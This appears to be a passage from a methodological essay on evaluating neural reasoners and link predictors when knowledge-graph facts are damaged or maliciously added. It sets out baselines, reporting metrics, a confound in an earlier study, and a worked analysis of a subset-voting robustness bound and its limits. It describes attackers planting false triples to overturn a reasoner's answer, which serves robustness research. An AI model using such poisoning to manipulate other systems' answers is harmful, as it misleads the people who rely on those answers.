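The network should be compared with a program that always answers "no", one that guesses the most common value, and a link predictor trained on the same samples. It should also be compared with a symbolic reasoner that tolerates contradictions, for example by setting aside every fact involved in a conflict. To be competitive when facts are missing, the symbolic reasoner needs default rules with weights estimated from the training samples. If some sources are more reliable than others, both the network and the symbolic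 reasoner should receive that information, each in a form it can use.

Canedo's study shows why the systems in a comparison need to be tested under the same conditions. At first, Canedo told the models that received triples to use only the supplied facts, but didn't give the models without triples this instruction. The triples seemed to make answers to the harder questions worse. When both groups got the instruction, the triples helped with questions of one to three steps, and Canedo retracted the earlier finding. The instruction alone reduced F1 from 0.299 to 0.035 for models without triples.

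For each kind and level of damage, the testers should publish:

- hit rates and false-alarm rates,
- separate scores for the damaged facts, the downstream queries and the unrelated queries,
- Brier scores, and accuracy at several cut-offs with the share of queries answered,
- total scores with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer,
- confidence intervals, the spread between trained networks, and how often those networks give the same answer.

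Such a test could show how often a reasoner answers correctly when similar samples are damaged in these ways, and whether it does better than a tolerant symbolic reasoner. It couldn't guarantee anything about other damage. Even if a network succeeded in all 500 cases of one kind, its true failure rate on that kind could be as high as about 0.6%. There are also about 2.5 × 10²¹ ways to delete ten facts from a DBpedia sample of 630 facts, too many to test, and an attacker needs to find only one that makes the reasoner fail.

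Guaranteeing reliability under untested damage requires a proof. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes one approach for link predictors, in which models vote based on random subsets of the triples. Suppose each subset includes any given triple with 10% probability, and 95% of the votes are for "kitchen". If an attacker adds one false triple, 90% of the subsets don't contain it, so their models vote as before and "kitchen" keeps at least 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the votes. After six added triples it still has at least 0.9⁶ × 95%, or 50.5%, so no choice of six false triples can overturn the majority.

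According to the formula in *The Deterministic Horizon*, the answer in this example would survive 13 changed triples. That number seems too high for added triples, because only about 25% of the subsets would contain none of the 13, and the rest could all switch their votes to another room. Even with a correct bound, each vote would use only a tenth of the facts and would likely be less accurate. The bound also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it would apply equally to a wrong answer that had 95% of the votes from the start.
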